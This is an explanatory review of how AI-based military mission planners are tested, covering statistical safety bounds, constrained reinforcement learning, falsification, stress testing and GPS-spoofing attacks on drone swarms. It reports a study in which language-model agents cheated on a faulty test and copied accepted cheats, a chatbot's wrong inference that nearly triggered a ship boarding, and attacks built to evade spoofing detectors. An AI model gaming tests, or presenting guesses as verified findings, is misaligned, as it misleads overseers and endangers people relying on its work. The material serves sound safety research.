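Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts events described by CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air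 when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's role.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the military called off the operation after officials found the mistake. The account is based on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

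Nothing in these accounts suggests that a language model planned the boarding. But suppose one had, under a rule that forces may board only after an intelligence report of weapons components and a commander's approval:

G (board → O reported ∧ O approved).

A plan based on the false report could satisfy this formula at every step, so a model checker would prove it compliant and a monitor would let it proceed. A simulated battle would not reveal the error either, because the simulated ship would carry whatever the report described. The same problem arises with the supply aircraft, whose agent enters only cells that it believes are clear.

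Rules about where a fact came from would prevent some errors. SOTERIA can require that a refund amount depend on an earlier lookup of the reservation, and a military version could require that any claim about cargo depend on the manifest. This would stop a model from inventing cargo without consulting any document. It would not have stopped this error, because the chatbot had information from the manifest but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

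A stricter rule would forbid boarding until a second person had compared the claim with the original documents. This is a data rule, so a monitor can enforce it, although the monitor can't detect whether the comparison was careful. To limit the delay, the staff could require the comparison only for claims labeled as inferred by a language model, much as Kekatos and colleagues mark conclusions from free text as "presumably" true. The label would have to stay attached when someone reformats the report. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot's guess reached commanders in the format they were used to trusting, and officials learned where it came from only when they checked later.

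## How much do simulated missions prove?

Even if nobody can verify a planner, testers can run it through thousands of simulated missions, count how often it breaks a limit, and calculate a statistical bound on its violation rate. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) points out that this works with any simulator, even when the planner is a language model. However, it does not establish whether the bound also holds in the field.

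### Counting clean missions

Suppose a planner breaks a limit in a fraction p of its missions. If the missions are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 5%, 59 missions would all be clean less than 5% of the time. Testers who see 59 clean missions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the general bound:

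p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 200 independent simulated missions produce no safety violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 1.5% per mission. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 missions without a violation. When the number of missions, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n, so a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many missions.

If some missions break a limit, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson method. Its upper bound after k violations in n missions is the rate at which k or fewer violations would occur exactly 5% of the time. In 200 missions, four violations give an upper bound of 4.5%, and five give one above 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests learned policies with this method rather than the usual normal approximation, because Clopper–Pearson's confidence is at least the stated level for any number of missions. The approximation is worst when there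 are no violations, because it then gives a margin of error of zero.

Both calculations require independent missions, so the *CORE-RL* procedure resets the simulator to a new random state for each one. If testers drew one weather pattern and flew all 59 missions in it, they would learn almost nothing about how the agent behaves in other weather.

A good planner can easily fail such a test. The supply aircraft with a 0.5% chance of loss on each move fails to return from about 3.9% of its eight-move sorties, which satisfies a 5% limit. Yet it would complete 59 simulated sorties without a loss only about 9% of the time. It would pass a test of 200 sorties that allows four losses about 10% of the time, and a test of 2,000 sorties about 70% of the time. A failed test therefore often means that the testers flew too few missions to determine whether the planner meets the limit.

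### Three meanings of "constraint"

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, applied these statistics to CONCORD, a system that learns to plan air missions in a commercial wargame simulator, Command: Modern Operations. They know of no earlier system that proposes a plan along with a tested probability that the plan will violate its constraints. A mission violates the constraints if too few crewed aircraft survive (in these scenarios, if even one is lost), if a surviving one returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace.

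"Constraint" can mean three things. Software can check some limits before the mission, such as a ban on routes through closed airspace, and remove the plans that break them. Other limits depend on how the mission unfolds, so they can only be limits on a rate, either averaged over all scenarios or applied to each scenario separately.

A small example shows how much this choice matters. A planner faces two equally likely contexts, A and B, and has three options in each. The risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time. The cautious plan earns 0.8 and never breaks a limit in A, but breaks one 10% of the time in B. Standing down earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit.

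| Instruction | Choice in A | Choice in B | Mean reward | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| At most 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| At most 5% in each context | Cautious | Cautious half the time, otherwise stand down | 0.675 | 5% |
| At most 5% for every plan used | Cautious | Stand down | 0.55 | 0% |
| The same, but without enough trials of the cautious plan | Stand down | Stand down | 0.30 | 0% |

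The average limit allows the cautious plan everywhere, because its risks of 0% in A and 10% in B average 5%. But a commander about to fly in B faces twice the agreed risk. The last row can occur because a learner has to estimate these percentages from trials. The learner needs 59 clean trials in A to show that the cautious plan is within the limit there.

### A learned set of admitted plans

CONCORD's policy makes one decision per mission. It chooses a complete course of action from 8,640 combinations, many of which amount to standing down. Bagci and colleagues propose a training method, HardNet-PPO, that restricts this choice to an admitted set. (PPO, proximal policy optimization, is a standard method of reinforcement learning.)

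Five neural networks predict how likely each plan is to break a limit, and they retrain as results come in. A plan enters the set only if it passes the checks that need no simulation and all five predictions are at most 5%. Standing down is always in the set. The software gives every other plan a zero probability of being chosen.

A learner that flew only admitted plans would never test whether the others were as risky as predicted. HardNet-PPO may therefore try other plans in a scenario, but only while violations there stay below 5% of the missions flown. One violation stops this exploration for about 20 missions.

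The software uses the last quarter of the training missions to calibrate the predictions. During these missions, the five networks stay fixed and the policy flies only admitted plans. Afterwards, the software finds, for each scenario, the highest predicted risk at which the calibration missions still pass the Clopper–Pearson test. In one run, 21 of a scenario's 400 calibration missions broke a limit, and the software cut the admission threshold from 5% to 1.3%. In the final test, the policy's preferred plan broke a limit in five of 200 missions.

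Bagci and colleagues call the admitted plans "certified" but explain that this is not a formal guarantee. The predictions can be wrong, the policy keeps changing during calibration, and the software picks the threshold using the same missions it checks, so the evidence for safety has to come from a separate test.

### Results in five scenarios

Bagci and colleagues compared seven learners in five fictional scenarios. They trained each learner three times from different random starting points, using 8,000 missions each time. They tested each of the 21 resulting policies on 200 new variations of every scenario, once with the plan the policy rated most likely and once with plans drawn at random from its probabilities.

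Four of the learners limit the average violation rate. PPO-Lag uses a penalty that rises while the rate is too high, and PPO-Lag+M also removes strike routes that cross closed airspace. CPO and FOCOPS keep each change to the policy small while moving the average towards the limit. ASCPO targets an upper bound on the risk instead, but it learned almost nothing in this setting.

| Learner | Violations in 3,000 missions, top plan | Highest rate in one scenario and run | Violations in 3,000 missions, sampled plans | Highest rate in one scenario and run | Mean reward, top plan |
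|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1,325 | 100% | 1,286 | 99.5% | 0.686 |
| PPO-Lag | 12 | 5.0% | 174 | 31.5% | 0.581 |
| PPO-Lag+M | 203 | 76.5% | 237 | 74.0% | 0.570 |
| CPO | 50 | 17.0% | 153 | 19.5% | 0.497 |
| FOCOPS | 12 | 4.5% | 87 | 21.5% | 0.500 |
| ASCPO | 25 | 10.0% | 540 | 39.0% | 0.349 |
| HardNet-PPO | 16 | 2.5% | 19 | 3.0% | 0.574 |

Without limits, PPO earned the highest reward and broke a limit in 44% of its missions. In three quarters of these violations it entered closed airspace, which the reward did not penalise.

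Two policies met a 5% limit on the average violation rate even though each was dangerous in one scenario. One CPO policy broke a limit in 3.4% of its missions overall, but all of these violations came from one scenario, where the rate was 17%. One PPO-Lag+M policy averaged 3.9% but reached 19.5% in a single scenario.

HardNet-PPO's top plans broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 missions, about 0.5%. The observed violation rate was at most 5% in all 15 combinations of scenario and training run, and the upper bound on that rate was at most 5% in 14. The remaining combination, with five violations in 200 missions, was inconclusive. PPO-Lag and FOCOPS did slightly better on top plans, with 12 violations each, so HardNet-PPO's clear advantage is in the sampled plans. That advantage might shrink with longer training, because half of the 12 runs with an average limit were still above 5% when training ended.

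These bounds apply only to the five scenarios. The test missions varied the layout at random, but the policies had trained on the same scenarios. In 72 of the 105 tests of top plans, the policy returned the same plan for all 200 variations, so it had mostly learned a fixed answer for each scenario. Such an answer may fail badly in other scenarios. A hand-written rule that Bagci and colleagues used for comparison had no violations in 200 missions in one scenario but 194 violations in another.

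### Why sampled plans are riskier

A learned policy gives each plan a probability, and even the most likely plan may have a low one. Training favours plans that do well, but many others keep some probability, including risky ones that the policy has rarely tried. At the end of training, CPO's policies were about as spread out as a choice among 800 to 1,200 equally likely plans. In one scenario, a PPO-Lag policy's most likely plan broke no limit in 200 missions, while plans sampled from the policy broke a limit in 63 missions.

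Staffs would see this difference if a tool offered alternatives to its first choice, as the DASH tools did, with hundreds of options per problem. Testing the top plan gives no bound for the rest of the list. HardNet-PPO performed almost equally well on both tests because it could offer only plans from the admitted set.

### Perfect safety by standing down

A rule that always stood down had no violations in 1,000 missions and passed the statistical test in every scenario, so a planner can pass without carrying out its mission. The rule earned a reward of 0.340, mostly because the aircraft survived.

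A learner can end up close to this rule without anyone intending it. In two of the five scenarios, PPO without limits found plans that earned about 0.7 and broke no limit in 200 missions, so good plans existed. The constrained learners rarely found such plans. Excluding ASCPO, these learners produced 30 top plans for these scenarios, of which 23 did not go ahead with the mission and only three were both safe and effective.

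HardNet-PPO's training records show how this happens. In one of these scenarios, two of its three runs went ahead with only 58 and 64 of 1,200 exploratory missions, and 55 of the 58 and 54 of the 64 broke a limit. Each violation paused exploration, so these runs never collected 59 clean trials of a good plan. The third run happened to find a good plan early and later went ahead with 397 of 400 calibration missions without a violation.

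Testers can't tell from the violation count whether a planner has failed to find a safe plan or faces a mission that has none. More simulation may help in the first case but not the second. Testers should therefore report how often the planner stands down and how much it achieves, alongside its violations. All 16 of HardNet-PPO's violations came from the ten combinations of scenario and run in which its plan was effective, so its violation rate there was 0.8%, compared with 0.5% overall. Another of its plans went ahead in all 200 missions and broke no limit but achieved nothing, so the stand-down rate alone doesn't show whether a plan is effective.

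### Repeated tests and retuning

The 95% confidence applies to a single test of a finished planner. Suppose the developers build 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 5%, and fly 59 new missions with each. Each version has a 4.8% chance of a clean test, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean test is about 63%. If the developers then present only that version, its clean test is weak evidence that its violation rate is below 5%. They can correct for this by dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 tests, which raises the number of clean missions each version needs from 59 to 117.

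The same correction applies to a planner tested in many scenarios. Bagci and colleagues calculated each bound separately. Claiming with 95% confidence that all 15 of HardNet-PPO's results for top plans are within the limit would require at most two violations in 200 for each test, instead of four. Twelve of the 15 meet that stricter standard.

Reusing the same missions is worse. If developers fix every failure they see in a set of 59 missions and rerun it, the planner will eventually pass all 59, even if it still fails often on others. Dividing the error allowance among the tests no longer corrects the bound, because the developers have fitted the planner to those missions.

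*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on software that classifies types of forest. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every round used the same test set to decide whether to keep one. With common selection methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement on separate data. The paper's remedy tells the language model only which change, if any, was accepted, and divides the error allowance among all possible histories of decisions. It accepted no false improvements, and the final program was about as good as the best alternative. The experiment did not involve planning or safety limits, but a team that retunes a planner against fixed missions has the same statistical problem.

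Retuning is normal in safety work. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers of the ACAS X family spent 15 months alternating between simulation and changes to the logic. If a simulator generates missions at random, developers can run an unbiased final test by drawing new missions after their last change.

### Estimating rare failures

Plain simulation becomes impractical when failures are rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that estimating a one-in-a-billion risk takes billions of simulated encounters. At CONCORD's speed of three to four seconds per mission, three billion missions would take one computer roughly 300 years. Even much more frequent failures take many runs to measure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Testers would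 need about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures, which would let them estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 10%.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the bias. If a condition has natural probability p and the simulator uses probability q, each failure under that condition counts as p/q of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

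Suppose the supply aircraft meets a severe headwind on one sortie in 1,000 and fails on 20% of those sorties. Headwinds then cause failures on 2 in 10,000 sorties, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably show none. If the simulator makes the headwind occur half the time, about 100 of the 1,000 runs will fail. Each failure is weighted by the real probability of a headwind divided by the simulated one, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 100 × 0.002/1,000 gives the correct rate of 2 in 10,000.

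Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a neural network to choose the disturbances at each moment of a run. They tested it on four simulated systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000, and used ten million ordinary runs of each to estimate the true rate. With 50,000 runs, ordinary simulation was wrong by an average of 74% for a model of the F-16's ground-avoidance system and 54% for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, while their method was wrong by 9% and 18% respectively.

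The main danger is a kind of failure that the testers did not think to make more common in the simulator. Suppose the supply aircraft also meets a severe tailwind on one sortie in 1,000, which carries it into the closed cell half the time. The true failure rate is then 7 in 10,000. But half the simulated runs now have headwinds, so tailwinds are even rarer. In about 78% of such tests, the testers would see no tailwind failures. They would report a failure rate of about 2 in 10,000, with an apparent error of only 10%, when the true rate is more than three times as high.

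Arief, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that an estimate can go wrong in this way while its measured error still looks acceptable. It also happened in Delecki and colleagues' experiments with a pendulum that could fall to either side. One of the older methods learned to push it only one way and underestimated the failure rate by about half.

Arief and colleagues' own method is designed to give an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of an exact estimate. It learns a region of conditions that contains every failure, and possibly some successes, and estimates the probability of that region. The bound is guaranteed only if making conditions more extreme in a given direction never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for a headwind but not for wind in general, because a shift towards a headwind can weaken a severe tailwind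 and so turn a failure into a success.

Importance sampling also needs the natural probability of each condition to calculate the weights. Weather records can supply it for wind, and radar tracks for civil air traffic. Nobody has such a record for an enemy who studies the planner and chooses the conditions, so testers also search for failures without estimating how often they would occur.

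## How do testers find failures and emergent behaviour under attack?

Falsification is a directed search, usually in simulation, for a run that violates a specification. Each violating run gives the developers a case to study, but the search does not provide a failure rate, as a test on randomly drawn missions would.

### Turning a rule into a margin

Almost every run passes, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which runs came close to failing, so it gives little guidance to a search for failures. Falsification tools therefore turn the specification into a margin, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the rule and negative when it breaks it. For "always more than 4 km from the threat", the tool subtracts 4 from the distance at each moment and takes the smallest result. Distances of 7, 5, 4.5 and 6 km give 3, 1, 0.5 and 2, so the margin is 0.5. For "eventually", the tool takes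 the largest value instead, and for "p and q" it takes the smaller of the two margins. An optimiser then varies the wind, the threat's movements or other inputs to search for a run with a negative margin.

The margin of the supply aircraft's fuel rule is the smallest value of f − (x + y) during the flight. On a trip to (3,1) and back in still air, this difference falls to 2 at the drop point and stays at 2 on the way home, so the margin is 2. If a gust doubles the fuel that one move burns, each gust lowers the margin by 1. The optimiser can therefore detect after one gust that it is closer to a violation, even though the aircraft still gets home. A third gust makes the margin negative.

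A search guided by margins can go wrong when a rule combines different units. If the aircraft must keep both its distance and its fuel reserve, the tool compares kilometres with units of fuel. It may keep trying to shrink a distance margin of 0.5 that no input can reduce, and miss a fuel margin of 2 that three gusts would use up. Testers can rescale the margins or search for each violation separately.

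Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a language model as the optimiser. In one test problem, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search varies seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, just within the limit. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which exceeds it.

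After each run, the language model receives the margin, the names of the signals and their values when the margin was smallest. The model needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 specifications. On six, it usually found a violation on the first run, which a purely numerical optimiser could do only by luck. The signal names probably help most when the way to break a rule is obvious, such as using full throttle to exceed a speed limit, and may help less with failures that would surprise an engineer.

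### Searching for the most likely failure

The run with the lowest margin may be too unlikely to matter. Suppose each of the supply aircraft's moves has a 10% chance of a gust. Gusts on the first five moves give the lowest possible margin, −3, but happen on only one flight in 100,000. Gusts on the first three moves and none on the fourth also break the fuel rule, and happen on about one flight in 1,100 (0.1³ × 0.9), so the staff needs to know about the second case much more than the first.

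Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to find the most likely failure by choosing disturbances, such as gusts or another aircraft's turns. The agent receives a bonus for causing a failure and a penalty that is larger for less likely disturbances. If it causes no failure, it also receives a penalty based on how far it was from causing one. Users need only a simulator and a probability for each disturbance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

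The best-known study, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), tested prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. The team had the prototype only as a compiled program and could not inspect its logic. They started 100 encounters between two aircraft from positions likely to lead to a near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A search algorithm controlled how the pilots flew when the system gave them no instructions, and it found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. Random sampling with equal computing time found none.

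The search steered each encounter towards a collision, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In 75 million simulated encounters without such steering, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 3.6 in 10,000.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, the system commanded all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each one received conflicting messages from the other two. No test with two aircraft could have revealed this fault. The developers already knew of it and were working on a fix.

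Other failures occurred only after pilots manoeuvred against their instructions, which they rarely do. The "most likely" failure is therefore only as credible as the simulator's probabilities.

### Simulating degraded conditions

To test a planner under degraded conditions, the simulator corrupts the information the planner receives but uses the true positions to check for vehicle collisions.

| Condition | What the simulator does |
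|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Adds a random error to each reading |
| False position | Shifts readings by an amount that an attacker might choose |
| Missing position | Withholds readings, so that the planner has only old ones |
| Lost links | Drops messages, at random or throughout an area |
| Delay | Delivers messages or carries out commands several steps late |
| Lost team members | Removes vehicles during the mission |

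Some simulators have these functions built in. *RflyUT-Sim* (2025), for example, can add severe weather, flying obstacles and drone malfunctions during a run.

Testers usually base the size of sensor errors on real equipment. *Rigidity-Based Multi-UAV Trajectory Optimization for Rapid Cooperative Emergency Target Localization* (2026) trained a policy for two drones with perfect knowledge of their own positions. It then tested the policy, without retraining, with position errors representing three navigation systems. These errors stayed within about 1, 3 or 20 metres 95% of the time.

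Random errors partly cancel out over a flight, but an attacker can push every reading in the most harmful direction. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained delivery drones against such an attacker. The drones keep apart by adjusting their speed, and each broadcasts its GPS position, so a false signal to one drone also corrupts the data its neighbours receive. At each step, with a set probability, the simulator shifts every reading a drone observes by the largest permitted amount, in whichever direction lowers the policy's estimate of its future reward. The trained policy had almost no collisions with up to 35% of observations corrupted, and did better than a policy trained without the attacker. The result assumes that false readings stay within limits based on GPS errors measured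 in cities.

Attackers who also try to avoid detection are harder to test for. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) examined a simulated drone that predicts its position from motion sensors and compares the prediction with each satellite reading. A large difference suggests a false signal. Panda searched for signals that harmed the mission as much as possible while keeping this difference small. Mission success fell from about 98% to 28–29%, and the median collision rate rose from 2% to 70–72%.

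The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on this attack, compared with nearly 1.0 on a conventional wave-shaped attack, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A monitor tested only against the conventional attack would have looked almost perfect.

Tests of lost links often drop messages at random. *AC-MASAC* (2026) reports that a drone swarm still coordinated well with about 10–20% of its messages missing, though it describes this result only qualitatively. A jammer may instead cut every link in an area at once, and we can learn little about that from random losses of 20%. Delay can be just as harmful. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to their first instruction, and several near-collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during that time. An instruction to climb that was correct when the system issued it then sent the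 lower aircraft up towards the other.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, de Souza and Endler, 2026) tested the loss of team members by removing drones at random while a team collected data from ground sensors. A policy trained with teams of one to eight drones completed 99.6% of its missions without losses and 99.7% at the higher of two loss rates. In a separate test, a policy trained only with teams of five succeeded much less often as losses became more frequent. Training with losses gave no consistent further benefit.

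The simulated losses were easier to handle than real ones because at least one drone always survived, and the survivors learned immediately which drones had been lost. The simulation did not test a damaged drone that keeps broadcasting an old position. Lamenza and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Opponents trained against a fixed policy

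An enemy who captures a drone can train an opponent against its planning software for as long as they like, and the software does not change in response. The best-known demonstration of this kind of attack comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the leading Go program at the time. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, even though KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. Human amateurs easily beat their program, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

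Even strong ordinary opponents had not exposed this weakness. Keeping the planner's software secret may not be enough to protect it, because the attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and people learned to carry it out themselves.

KataGo's developers then tried to remove the weakness by training the program on hand-written positions based on the attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a different attack that still beat the retrained program in 91% of games, at a moderate level of search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

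Developers of planners can learn the most from the repeated rounds of attack and retraining. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), each retrained version could resist every opponent from earlier rounds. After nine rounds, a new opponent still won 42% of games, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Developers who replayed only the old attacks would have wrongly concluded that they had solved the problem.

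Newer work on defences has found the same pattern in games with several parties. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining the victims against known attackers did not protect them well. A stronger defence, PATROL, worked when one victim faced one known attacker, but failed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

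Developers can also vary the opponents during training. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) draws them from a growing pool that begins with a hand-programmed expert. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) trains a drone and an adversary together and blends the adversary's commands into the drone's. Both approaches expose the planner to more kinds of attack, but testing it against opponents from training cannot show how it will perform against new ones.

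### Measuring the behaviour of a group

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a system or group that nobody specified and that testers cannot find by inspecting each part separately. To measure it, they choose a collective property, a quantity that depends on the group as a whole, such as the smallest distance between any two drones. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) defines about 55 properties for a group of robots, including the probability that a robot enters the red zone of a fire exit and the probability that at least two are in the amber zone.

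Testers then run a parameter sweep, changing one condition step by step to find where the property deteriorates. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) does this for single drones by increasing the wind or payload until the controller fails. For a swarm, testers can vary the drones' spacing, the share of lost messages or the number of drones, since a swarm that works well with five drones may fail with fifteen.

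Exhaustive model checking soon becomes impractical for groups of robots. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which it was feasible only with fewer than four. The usual alternative is statistical model checking, which estimates the property from independent simulations, much as testers do for a single planner. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) explains that the tool keeps running simulations until the estimate is as precise as the user requires. About 385 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. That number is the same for five drones or 500, although each run takes longer with more drones.

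*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to models of robots that use ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Its running time grew in proportion to model size rather than exponentially. *AERoS* (2023) suggests using simulation or physical tests for requirements about a faulty motor, whose physics is hard to model formally, and a probabilistic model for questions such as how long robots remain in each state.

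Simulation testing, like a proof, requires someone to specify in advance which property to check. Otherwise, a failure such as a blocked fire exit may occur in a thousand simulations without anyone noticing.

### A false position that makes other drones crash

In a swarm, an error in one drone can make another crash. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes five simulated drones flying past an obstacle towards a destination. Drone 5 is about to pass the obstacle on the right when an attacker falsifies drone 4's position. Drone 4 drifts away, and the swarm's rule for staying together pulls drone 5 after it. This pull outweighs the rule for avoiding obstacles, so drone 5 hits the obstacle, while drone 4, the only drone under attack, is undamaged.

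Yao and colleagues tested two well-known control algorithms, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber, with false positions 5 or 10 metres from the true one. Many detectors ignore errors this small because ordinary GPS errors can be as large. For each setting, a search tool looked for a successful attack in 100 missions. The table gives the percentage of missions in which it found one:

| Algorithm | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
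|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable in every row. Yao and colleagues attribute this to crowding, which leaves less room to avoid collisions. An attacker also has more choices, since five drones form 20 target-victim pairs and fifteen form 210. The false signal had to last only 1.15 seconds on average with Olfati-Saber.

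These percentages measure how often an attack exists, not how often a real attacker would succeed. The simulated attacker knew the algorithm, the route and the obstacle's location, and there was no wind. Still, the drones followed their rules correctly, so checking each drone's program against those rules would not have revealed the problem.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Groups of language-model agents can also behave differently from single agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that returns the answer the faulty test expects. An agent could follow the rule by submitting correct code that failed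 that test or by reporting the fault.

With the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only work that followed the rules.

Part of the rise from 7% to 94% came from a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Seeing an accepted cheat therefore does increase cheating, but the size of the increase depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where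 it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from teammates worked much better when the earlier cheat had no label (20% of agents cheated) than when the record marked it as accepted (82%).

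Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. But in a separate experiment, where agents moved on to a second problem within the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% if an accepted cheat had been in view earlier and 32% if the earlier record had been empty.

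All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages do not predict how military planning agents would behave. But planning tools can also combine an automatic check, a shared record of what passed, and agents that read the record. If a checker wrongly accepts a plan that evades an airspace rule, other agents may copy the method. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this copying. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

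### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, because the result depends on the search method, the computing time and the disturbances permitted. Yao and colleagues' first tool, which ranked pairs of drones by a measure of influence that did not suit the shape of Olfati-Saber swarms, found no attack on that algorithm. That result alone would have made Olfati-Saber look like the safer choice, but their second tool, which produced the results in the table, found attacks in 61% to 100% of missions with the same algorithm.

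Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which their search found no near-collision were safe or whether the search had missed one. The search found more failures when it had more computing time. A search that finds no failures is better evidence of safety if the testers have planted known faults and shown that the tool finds them, and if several different methods also find nothing.

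Testing can prove that a planner is safe only if it covers every case. If at most two gusts can hit the supply aircraft on its eight moves to (3,1) and back, there are only 37 possible gust patterns. Testers can run them all and so prove that two gusts never break the fuel rule for that route and model, but the proof doesn't cover three gusts.

### Fixing a failure without fitting the test

Once a search has found a failure, developers should keep that run as a permanent test, look for the cause of the failure, and check that the repair has not created a new failure elsewhere. Lee and colleagues have a version of adaptive stress testing for this last check, which runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. In 2,700 encounters, they found ten in which ACAS X could have a near-collision that the older system, TCAS, avoided, and 22 in which the reverse was true.

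After the last change, testers need to train new opponents from scratch against the repaired planner, preferably with a search method the developers have not used. The Go results show why replaying old attacks is not enough.

Correcting a failure that testers find may not remove its cause. Suppose a search finds that gusts on the first three moves leave the supply aircraft without enough fuel to return from (3,1). Developers could retrain the network until it turns back in that case, but it might still fail when gusts hit the second, fifth and seventh moves. A monitor that enforces f ≥ 2(x + y) would cover every pattern, because it reserves enough fuel for a gust on each move home. The aircraft could then no longer deliver to (3,1), where it would need 8 units of fuel on arrival and has at most 6. It could reach drop points three moves from base if it met at most one gust on the way out.

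## Do results from simulation hold in the field?

A planner can behave differently in the world than in a simulator, which engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Suppose the supply aircraft is at (3,1) with 6 units of fuel. The hand-programmed planner may order an outward move because f ≥ x + y + 2. The aircraft reaches (4,1) with 5 units, exactly enough for the five moves home. A headwind then doubles the fuel each move uses. Two moves toward base use 4 units, leaving the aircraft stranded three cells away with 1 unit.

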